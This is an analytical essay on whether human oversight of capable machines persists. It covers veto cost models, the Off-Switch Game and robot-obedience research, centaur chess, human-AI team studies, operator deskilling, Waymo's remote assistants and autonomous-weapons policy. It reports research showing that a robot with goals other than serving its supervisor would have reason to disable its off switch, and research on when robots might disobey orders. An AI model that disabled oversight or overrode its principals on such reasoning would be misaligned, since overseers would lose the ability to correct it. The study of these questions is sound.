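A simple model shows when the balance tips. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the literature. Suppose a person reviews every decision a machine makes and can veto it. On average, each review is worth

*q·c·L* − (1 − *q*)·*f·G* − *d*

where *q* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the person catches, and *L* is the loss from an error that goes through. The person also wrongly overturns a share *f* of the machine's correct choices, which loses *G* each time. The review itself costs *d* in wages and delay. (In combat the delay may matter far more than the wages.)

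Say the person catches half of the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct choices, with *G* = 100 and *d* = 1:

| Machine's error rate | Loss per machine error | Value of the veto per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | +2.2 |
| 1% | 100 | −2.5 |
| 1% | 10,000 | +47 |

The veto stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 5.8% with a loss of 100, or about 0.06% with a loss of 10,000. As the machine improves, routine review therefore becomes wasteful long before review that guards against disasters does.

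In the last row, every error is a disaster, which is rarely true. If only one decision in 100 is dangerous, and an error on any other decision causes a loss of 100, reviewing everything loses about 2 per decision. Reviewing only the dangerous decisions still gains 47 on each of them. A warehouse could let its robots place cartons without approval but require a person's approval before a robot enters an aisle where people are working. This works only if someone can tell in advance which decisions are dangerous.

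Wrong aims are harder to express as an error rate, because tests usually measure *q* against the goal the machine already has. In Plus One Robotics' example, a robot jams the sorting line with the contents of a burst parcel, yet it could still score well at picking. It would also make the same mistake with every burst parcel, so a person who noticed the problem once could prevent many more, even if they were bad at picking themselves.

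The model also shows why firms might drop supervisors too early. An employer pays all of *d*, but other people may bear much of *L*, for instance if a robot injures a passer-by. Legal duties of oversight can correct for this by making firms keep a reviewer they would not otherwise pay for.

### When a machine should accept a veto

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the same choice from the machine's side. In the game, a robot aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what she wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the off switch. The game assigns a value of zero to being switched off.

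For example, suppose the robot calculates a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 to its supervisor and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If she always chooses correctly, waiting for her decision is worth 6, because she allows the good action and blocks the bad one. If she chooses wrongly 30% of the time, waiting is worth 3, still better than acting, but at 40% it is no better. A robot that was 95% sure would gain from waiting only if she erred less than 5% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, deferring helps only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

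Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a more general version. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the gain from waiting is

Δ = *σ*²·E[*π*′] − |*μ*|·Pr(*C*)

Here *π* is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, and *π*′ is how steeply that probability rises with the action's true value to her. Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and her choices closely follow her interests. The second is large when the robot expects the action to matter a lot and she often overrides the robot. A robot that was certain of her wishes should defer only if she never made mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

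A designer could make a robot defer more by programming it to be less certain than its evidence justifies. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this reduced the value the robot produced, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. A company competing on performance would therefore have a reason not to build robots that defer more than necessary.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the problem to a series of orders, where obedience has a similar drawback. A robot that always obeys can't do better than the orders it receives, but one that uses past orders to work out what the person wants can sometimes do better by disobeying. If its model of her is correct, it does at least as well on average as an obedient robot. In the long run, such a robot follows only the orders that are right, so its advantage is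 greater the more mistakes she makes.

This can change if the model leaves out something she cares about. A delivery robot whose model left out noise might treat an order to avoid a street at night as a mistake. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with such omissions could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model did less harm. Robots with these additions obeyed more often and still did better than fully obedient ones.

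Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect an omission in its model. It obeys its first ten orders regardless, then checks how many it would have followed if each had been the only order it had ever received. If that number is well below ten, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should "err on the side of obedience" until their models are better.

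In both papers, deferring to people is useful because they know things about their own wishes that the robot doesn't. They could easily keep that advantage after robots surpass them at driving or assembly, but it shrinks as the robot learns what they want. Both papers assume that the robot's goal is to serve the person. If it had another goal, the person would have much more reason to want an off switch, and the robot would usually have a reason to disable it.

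### When people stopped helping chess engines

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that had surpassed them. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the next year Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults an engine (a chess program). Eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 were open to people, engines, and mixed teams (centaurs). *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that a centaur consistently took first place, although the engines were already stronger than any person. People could therefore remain useful for years after engines had become better players.

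Their advantage looks smaller when measured move by move. University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* describes an analysis of those years' games by a later engine, Stockfish 4. Of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choices, 85 came from the freestyle tournaments. But ranked by average size of error, the freestyle entries did slightly worse than engines playing alone.

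In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared the same players in ordinary, centaur (human plus engine) and engine-only chess tournaments. In the tournaments with engines, a person's chess ability no longer predicted results. Skill at selecting and tuning engines mattered, and it was unrelated or even negatively related to chess skill.

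That contribution did not last either. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the human partner's main job was often to decide which engine to trust when two disagreed. Engines then became so strong that this no longer helped. When engines with very different styles appeared, choosing between them became useful again, but by then a program could make the choice. One system that combined up to ten decision-making programs, starting with DeepMind's AlphaZero, played better than AlphaZero alone. The human contribution must have faded sometime between 2008 and 2024.

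Human help may still have some value in chess. Correspondence chess gives players days to think about each move and lets them use engines, and people still win its championships. But in the 32nd world championship, almost nobody won or lost more than two games, according to a US Chess forum thread, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*. Perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, so a person may have little left to improve.

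Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulated teams to investigate why a weaker partner's help is so hard to use. They paired Maia, a program trained to play like a strong amateur, with Leela, which had learnt entirely by playing itself. The team played 1,000 games against Stockfish. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. The scores below count a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, with Maia and Leela at similar strength:

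| Who chooses the move | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| A stronger chess engine as manager | 0.48–0.50 |
| A network trained on the team's results | 0.54 |
| A near-ideal manager that can simulate the rest of the game | 0.80 |

The trained network saw only the position on the board, not the moves it was choosing between, yet it did better than the chess expert. It had learnt which partner to rely on in which positions. The expert evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, but the weaker players had to do that.

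Shoresh and Loewenstein then made Leela stronger while leaving Maia unchanged. Both realistic managers soon stopped outperforming Leela alone. The near-ideal manager still did better, so some of Maia's moves must still have been better for the team, but the other managers could not identify them. A human supervisor of a superior machine may be in the same position. The person is sometimes right when the machine is wrong, but this helps only if somebody can recognise when that happens.

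Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, call the human an "asymmetric error channel" once the machine is better, because the human has many more chances to spoil the machine's choice than to improve it. They add that people can still be valuable in setting objectives, choosing tools and handling exceptions. Chess offers little evidence about setting objectives, because its rules define winning, whereas a warehouse owner has to decide what counts as success.

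### Experiments with people and AI

The results of studies of human-AI teams depend heavily on what the team is compared with. A doctor may do better with AI than without it, which Ciancarini and Pareschi call augmentation. To show synergy, the doctor and AI together must also do better than the AI alone. Only synergy gives an employer who cares about performance a reason to keep both.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest synthesis so far, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, human-AI teams did better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners working alone, a fairly small difference. MIT Sloan reports that combinations were most promising where people outperformed the AI and in tasks that involved creating content. When the AI was better, giving people the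 final decision made the results worse. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, mentions a test of spotting fake reviews in which the AI was right 73% of the time alone and less often with a person added.

These experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they are a poor measure of what AI can do now, but the pattern may still hold. If teams lose when the AI is the stronger partner, better AI should cause losses in more kinds of decision. However, an average across many tasks is weak evidence about a supervisor who has years of experience with one machine, or whose only job is to prevent disasters.

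Later evidence is mixed. In Emma Wiles's experiment, the way an organisation presented its AI affected how many errors managers caught, so poor supervision is partly a design problem. *Effective Generative AI* (2024) cites research by Orfanoudaki and colleagues in which combining experts' intuition with a machine-learning algorithm outperformed both the best algorithm and the best experts. An algorithm can use a person's judgement as another input without giving that person a veto, which may avoid many of the mistaken overrides.

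### Failing attention

The veto model treats the share of errors a person catches as fixed, but that share probably falls as the machine improves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about operators in chemical plants and similar industries. Citing earlier research, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

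An alert operator may still not understand the situation well enough to take over. Bainbridge reported that operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has no such preparation, and neither does a remote assistant called to help a stuck driverless car.

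A person also can't check each of the computer's decisions in real time, because a company usually installs a computer to decide faster than people and take more into account. The computer could use slower methods that the operator can follow, but this would give up some of its advantage. Bainbridge thought operators could realistically judge only whether the computer's decisions were broadly acceptable.

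Even the large benefit in the last row of the veto table depends on the supervisor's attention. If they caught only 2% of the errors instead of half, a gain of 47 per decision would become a loss of about 1.

### How skill loss narrows the gap

Operators also lose skills they don't use. Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level, whereas a novice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual.

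Some recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas. It compares 1,443 examinations done without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced it and the rest in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network, so the true effect could be quite small or very large.

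Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Their analysis adjusted for patients' age and sex, and AI exposure was still associated with lower odds of finding an adenoma. But Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Three months is also too short to show whether such a loss of skill would last. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different study by Okumura and colleagues, describes that study's findings as reassuring.

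The Polish study measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they supervised it, so it is most relevant when a machine fails and a person has to take over. Patients may still be better off overall if doctors with AI find more adenomas than doctors ever found alone.

If the effect is real, the gap in judgement can narrow because the person gets worse as well as because the machine improves. Suppose a person makes the right choice 95% of the time and a machine 90%. If the machine improves by one percentage point a year, it catches up in five years, or in two and a half if the person also loses one point a year.

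Practice can prevent some of this, but practising on the real task becomes more expensive as the machine improves. In the case where each error costs 10,000 and the machine errs 1% of the time, suppose operators err 10% of the time and take over one decision in 20 to stay in practice. Their extra mistakes cost an average of 45 per decision, which nearly cancels the veto's benefit of 47. Bainbridge recommended simulators where hands-on practice was not possible, but a simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. She also pointed out that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. That rarity also makes it easiest for the owners of these systems to believe that training is a waste of money.

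The loss of skill can become permanent when the workforce changes. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. A firm that compared its machines with those later operators would find a wider gap and have a stronger case for removing the operators, even though automation had caused part of the gap.

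## What has happened to the human role in driverless cars?

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, gives more than 400,000 paid rides a week with nobody at the wheel, and about 70 people provide remote guidance to the whole fleet. People no longer steer or supervise from inside these cars, but the companies that own the cars and the governments that license them can still take them off the road, and have done so.

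### Out of the driver's seat

Companies usually remove the driver in stages. A safety driver first sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. That person may then move to the passenger seat, and finally to a remote desk that serves many cars.

Tesla appears to have taken about 14 months to remove the safety monitors from its robotaxis in Austin, Texas. When the service opened in June 2025, each car carried a monitor in the front passenger seat (Geo News, *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*). In January 2026 Tesla began offering rides in a few cars with no monitor, though observers reported that another car was following them. By August the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running unsupervised (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). In the San Francisco Bay Area, a monitor still sat in the driver's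 seat at the time of the January launch (Klender, 2026, *Tesla launches public Robotaxi rides in Austin with no Safety Monitor*).

The Chinese company Baidu puts safety operators back in its cars when it enters some new cities. Its Apollo Go service completed 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter of 2026, but its London tests began that July with safety operators on board, according to Baidu (2026). In the same week, Apollo Go started tests in Hong Kong with nobody on board, which the city's Transport Department had just permitted. Whether a car carries a safety operator therefore depends on the local permit as well as the software.

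### What the person at the desk may do

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, answered that its specialists can only give a truck information or advice, much as a dispatcher does for a human driver. If nobody responds, the truck should do something safe, such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility's staff can also approve a vehicle's proposal to act outside its pre-approved behaviour.

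Waymo's cars send a request to a human agent when a scene is ambiguous. The agent might suggest a path around an obstacle, and the exchange typically lasts seconds. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the car resolves the vast majority of its requests by itself before an agent answers, and it can reject the advice it gets. This reverses the usual approval arrangement, in which a person can reject what the machine proposes.

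All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, cites a federal investigation that casts doubt on this. A Waymo illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, which shows that remote staff can cause serious mistakes even when they can't steer.

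Tesla's operators can also move a car a short way forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive it, but they can take over only while it is almost stationary.

Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour makes sense because the signal takes time to travel. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car covers about 1.3 metres in that time at 10 miles per hour, but more than 5 metres at 40. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres, so sending a picture and receiving a reply would take about 300 milliseconds even if the agent reacted instantly. Even skilled remote staff would therefore struggle to take over ordinary driving in an emergency.

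### How many cars one person covers

Waymo is the only company whose figures allow a calculation of cars per agent. In February 2026, it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent, according to Waymo (2026). Roughly half of those agents were in the Philippines.

| Company | Scale | Cars per remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 4,000 cars in October 2026; over 400,000 paid rides a week in February | About 43 in February |
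| Tesla | One million miles with no monitor on board by September 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Apollo Go | About 246,000 driverless rides a week in early 2026 | Not stated |

The Tesla figure comes from James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. Waymo's cars drive that far in less than two days.

The ratio of 43 includes cars that are parked or charging, so distance driven is a better guide to how much human work remains. Waymo's four million miles a week come to about 340 miles for every hour an agent is on duty. At an average city speed of 15 miles per hour, a person would need about 23 hours to drive that far, so by this rough measure each agent has replaced about 23 drivers.

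It is much harder to tell from staffing figures how often the cars need help. If each answer took 20 seconds and agents never paused, they could answer one request for every two miles driven. The true rate may be far lower, but all seven companies refused to disclose it to Markey. Waymo said that requests per mile had fallen materially. Motional, like Plus One Robotics, can use its staff's interventions as training data.

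Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). At February's ratio it would need about 470 agents on duty. If it kept only 70, each would have to cover nearly 290 cars.

A ratio of staff to cars that works on an average day can fail when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered thousands of dark traffic lights. The software could treat these as four-way stops, but some cars sent staff a request for confirmation first, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Cars held up traffic while they waited, and Waymo suspended the service. If 1,000 cars sent requests at the same moment and 70 staff took 20 seconds to answer each one, the last car would wait about five minutes.

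### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo's own safety researchers wrote the newest peer-reviewed comparison of its cars with human drivers, which covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) sorted crashes into eleven types and compared Waymo's rates per mile with human rates calculated from police reports and state mileage data. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Human Progress reports reductions in injury crashes of 96% at intersections, 92% for pedestrians, 82% for cyclists and 74% for side impacts.

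Waymo has since extended the comparison on its website to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. The intervals below are calculated from Waymo's crash counts and treat the human benchmark as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
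| Injury, at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
| Injury, front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. That may explain why it does least well in front-to-rear crashes, since a careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

The benchmark covers passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to police. That is a national estimate and could be wrong for these cities, but Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes without this adjustment.

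Insurance claims provide a check independent of police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for drivers of the latest cars with driver-assistance systems. So better brakes and sensors in newer cars explain little of the difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal crash reports and needs no mileage data. It can't compare crash rates, but the mix of crash types also suggests that driverless cars do particularly well at intersections and in avoiding single-vehicle crashes.

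It is still unclear how Waymo compares with human drivers on deaths. The US has roughly 1.25 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would cause about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles and would have an even chance of causing none. Over 271.3 million miles, the expected number is still only about 3.4. On its website, Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, which gives more data but could hide a difference in fatal crashes. Tesla's million miles are too few to compare even serious injuries, since human drivers would have only about 0.2 serious-injury crashes in that distance.

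The studies also compare Waymo with ordinary drivers, and they show that the software drives more safely than people do on these roads. They don't include a Waymo with an attentive safety driver on board, so they don't show whether having one would prevent more crashes than it caused.

### From road tests to service

Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, but Waymo didn't open rides without a safety driver to the general public around Phoenix until October 2020. Arizona had welcomed driverless testing since 2015 and imposed few conditions, so most of those eleven years probably went on making the cars dependable. That slow progress makes Lee cautious about other robots.

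Permits had a clearer effect in San Francisco. California's Public Utilities Commission didn't let Waymo charge for driverless rides there at all hours until August 2023, nearly three years after the Phoenix service opened. Permits therefore explain at most three of the 17 years, and probably less, because San Francisco is also harder to drive in.

By then the cars already had a good safety record. *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system* (Victor, Kusano and colleagues) found no reported injuries in the first million miles with nobody at the wheel. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) found an injury crash rate about 80% below the human rate over 7.1 million miles to the end of October 2023. Waymo was giving only about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023. Its total driverless mileage has since doubled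 about every six months, and weekly rides reached 250,000 in April 2025. eWeek suggested that this growth could bring a million rides a week by early 2026, but the figure in February 2026 was just over 400,000.

Cost now seems to be a larger obstacle than reliability. Waymo recently borrowed $5 billion to pay for expansion, according to Stumpf. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger. Each paid mile therefore costs almost twice as much as a driven one. Cost and reliability are related, since a more reliable car needs fewer repairs and less remote help. But three years after the first large safety comparison, Waymo still drives only about one mile for every 15,000 that Americans drive.

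### Who can still stop the cars

In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. Three weeks earlier, a car with a human driver had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and thrown her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The department said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless cars in every other city within days, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, decisions that the software had no way to block.

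The case also shows a weakness in the fallback companies rely on when remote help fails. Pulling over is usually safe, but here it made the injuries worse because the car didn't recognise that someone was underneath it.

Regulators also decide when driverless service may begin. Apollo Go needed a permit from Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority to test there without safety drivers, and Baidu (2026) announced the permit in January. Apollo Go opened a commercial service in March and had joined Uber's app by August, according to Baidu's announcement of the Uber launch.

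City governments may have much less power over driverless cars than state regulators. San Francisco officials objected to an expansion of driverless taxis after the cars had blocked streets and fire engines, but the state commission approved it in August 2023.

A regulator that can suspend a permit may not have enough information to know when it should. Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, and it couldn't learn how often remote workers step in. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey wants federal oversight of these workers. Without data on requests for help, officials have to rely heavily on crash reports, which come too late to prevent the crashes they describe.

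Driving therefore supports the argument about operators quite strongly. Once the software was good enough, companies took the person out of the car, and they are now making each remote worker responsible for more of the driving. Driving does not yet support the claim that owners and states also lose control, because Waymo decides where its cars go and when to withdraw them, and California can overrule Waymo.

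Driverless taxis also still depend on people for physical work. Waymo's letter lists mechanics, electricians and staff who prepare the cars for passengers. If these workers all stopped, the service would soon stop too, so by Cotra's measure driverless taxis haven't reached even adequacy.

Officials can also ground a fleet at present without causing much disruption. Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026, but if the state suspended the service, most of those passengers could call a human driver, take a bus or use their own car. In a city where driverless cars provided most journeys and few people still drove for a living, the same order would leave much of the population unable to get to work, so officials would need a much better reason to issue it, even though they would have the same legal power.

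## Do armed forces keep humans in command as weapons become more autonomous?

Armed forces still put people in command, but US military planners now expect weapons that attack without waiting for a person's approval. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to anticipate "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg report on the unpublished document. According to the doctrine, a person currently initiates each action.

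Human control is harder to maintain in war than in driving. A robotaxi that waits for a remote assistant holds up traffic, but a drone that waits may lose its target or be shot down. The enemy can also prolong the wait by jamming the radio link between the drone and its operator. And two armies at war have no regulator above them that can ground their fleets, as California can ground Waymo's.

### Approving, stopping or only setting the mission

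A person can have any of three roles in an attack, which military writers usually call being in, on or out of the loop:

| The person's role | Who makes the final choice of target | What happens if the enemy jams the link |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each strike (in the loop) | The person | The weapon can't attack |
| Can only stop a strike (on the loop) | The machine, unless the person intervenes | The weapon attacks and nobody can stop it |
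| Only sets the mission (out of the loop) | The machine, within limits set in advance | Nothing changes |

The Pentagon's 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, covers the last two rows. In both, once someone has activated the weapon, it can select and attack targets without further human action.

An officer can lose the power to stop a strike without any change in the rules. Suppose 50 drones each send an officer a picture of a target at the same moment, and the officer needs six seconds per picture, about as long as a crew chief at Plus One Robotics needs for a parcel. Checking all 50 takes five minutes. If the drones must wait for approval, the last one waits that long. If they can strike unless the officer stops them, most of the strikes will be over by then, and in practice the officer will only have set the mission.

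Designers could make a weapon abandon its attack whenever it loses contact. That would preserve the officer's veto, but the enemy could then stop the attack just by jamming the link.

### The robot swarm simulations

In 2020 the US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, were running virtual battles to find out what happens when soldiers command highly autonomous machines. Sydney J. Freedberg reported on them for Breaking Defense from an army conference. The programme, System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU), simulated a company of 200 to 300 soldiers with swarms of drones and ground robots, and real soldiers commanded the simulated machines. Once given a mission, a swarm was supposed to organise itself, recognise threats and targets, and deal with them. The army's physical robotic vehicles were far less independent, and each needed a remote driver and a remote gunner.

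An expert on the programme said the soldiers "constantly want to interrupt" the machines. This slowed the swarm, because it had to send a picture of the target and wait for someone to look at it and press a button. It also made the swarm depend on a connection good enough for pictures or video, which is hard to maintain while an enemy is jamming signals and bombing transmitters.

Close direction also limited the machines to tactics people could think of. An army team had run hundreds of thousands of virtual fights, and a senior army scientist described watching the AI discover "very tricky and interesting tactics" on its own. Most of the strange tactics an AI tries in such games fail, but it can play enough games to find the few that work.

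The expert concluded that an army that slows its AI to human speed will lose. Smithsonian magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* later presented this prediction as a result, reporting that interruptions slowed units enough to make them lose against companies with less human involvement. Freedberg's original article contains only the prediction, with no win rates or measurements of the delay. The army let reporters attend only if they did not name the speakers.

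The simulation was also much simpler than a battlefield, and AI could not yet do the same in the real world, according to Breaking Defense. The benefit of human approval depends on how often the machine is wrong. If a simulated drone never mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, checking its targets can only slow it down. The simulations are therefore decent evidence that soldiers interfere often and that interference is slow, but little evidence about whether an army would do better overall without human interference.

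### Guidance in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine increasingly rely on autonomous systems to hit targets, according to the Ukrainian outlet Glavcom, relaying a September 2026 Washington Post report. That description could cover two very different arrangements.

In the more limited one, a person steers the drone, finds a target and marks it, and software takes over for the last seconds. A drone flying at 100 km/h that loses its link 500 metres from a truck has 18 seconds left to fly. A truck moving at 36 km/h travels 180 metres in that time, so a drone that held its course would miss. Software that keeps the truck in the centre of the camera image can follow it without a link. The person has still chosen the target, but can no longer call off the attack if, say, a bus pulls up beside the truck.

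When a weapon chooses its own targets, nobody has seen the specific target beforehand. The operator specifies a kind of target, such as a truck, and an area to search, sometimes called a "kill box", and the software attacks whatever matches. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

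Jamming gives both armies in Ukraine a reason to let software guide weapons in the last seconds before impact, but public evidence rarely shows how often software also chooses the target. Anews notes that available information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks. A video of a drone hitting a truck looks the same whether a person or a program picked the truck. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, observed that people and machines usually work as teams even where the most autonomous systems are in use. This makes it unlikely that software was choosing most targets by itself in late 2025, though Kahn was describing military AI in general, not counting strikes in Ukraine.

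An army might be able to move from one of the two arrangements to the other largely by changing the software on drones it already has. To follow a truck that passes behind a tree, software has to recognise the truck when it reappears, and a program that can recognise trucks might also be able to search for them.

### What US policy requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires weapons to go through reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* points out that this standard falls far short of the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want. *DOD Updates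 Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the directive also obliges anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest published version.

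The president's memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action as needed. This definition does not require an officer to approve every strike. Being able to stop a strike would be enough, at least while the communications link works.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That can be true of current practice, but according to NDTV, the new doctrine warns that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

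Another difficulty is that software may do much of the choosing before any weapon is involved. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes that the Pentagon treat the software linking the detection of a target to the attack as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise, a missile could count as an ordinary weapon because a person launched it, even if a program had found the target, ranked it and recommended the strike.

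### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026, Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier which develops the Claude AI models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon had adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March, it took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes as unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

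Neither side wanted software to have the final authority, but they disagreed about whether a private company may limit how far an elected government automates its weapons. The government argues that soldiers need to know their tools will work when needed, so NSPM-11 requires that no company be able to disable or restrict an AI system they depend on. The case for Anthropic's position is that, under the pressure of war, a limit in a contract is harder for the military to drop than one it sets for itself.

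NSPM-11 strongly favors the government. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as applying to AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The argument that competition removes human operators depends on competitors being free to remove them, and the memorandum eliminates one thing that could have stopped the US military from doing so.

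### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new rule.

Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reported that a group of government experts agreed on 4 September 2026 on elements that a future agreement could contain. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* summarises a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats had first weakened the text in about 15 hours of closed talks. They removed requirements that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, and a provision for a person to check certain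 targets identified by AI before a strike.

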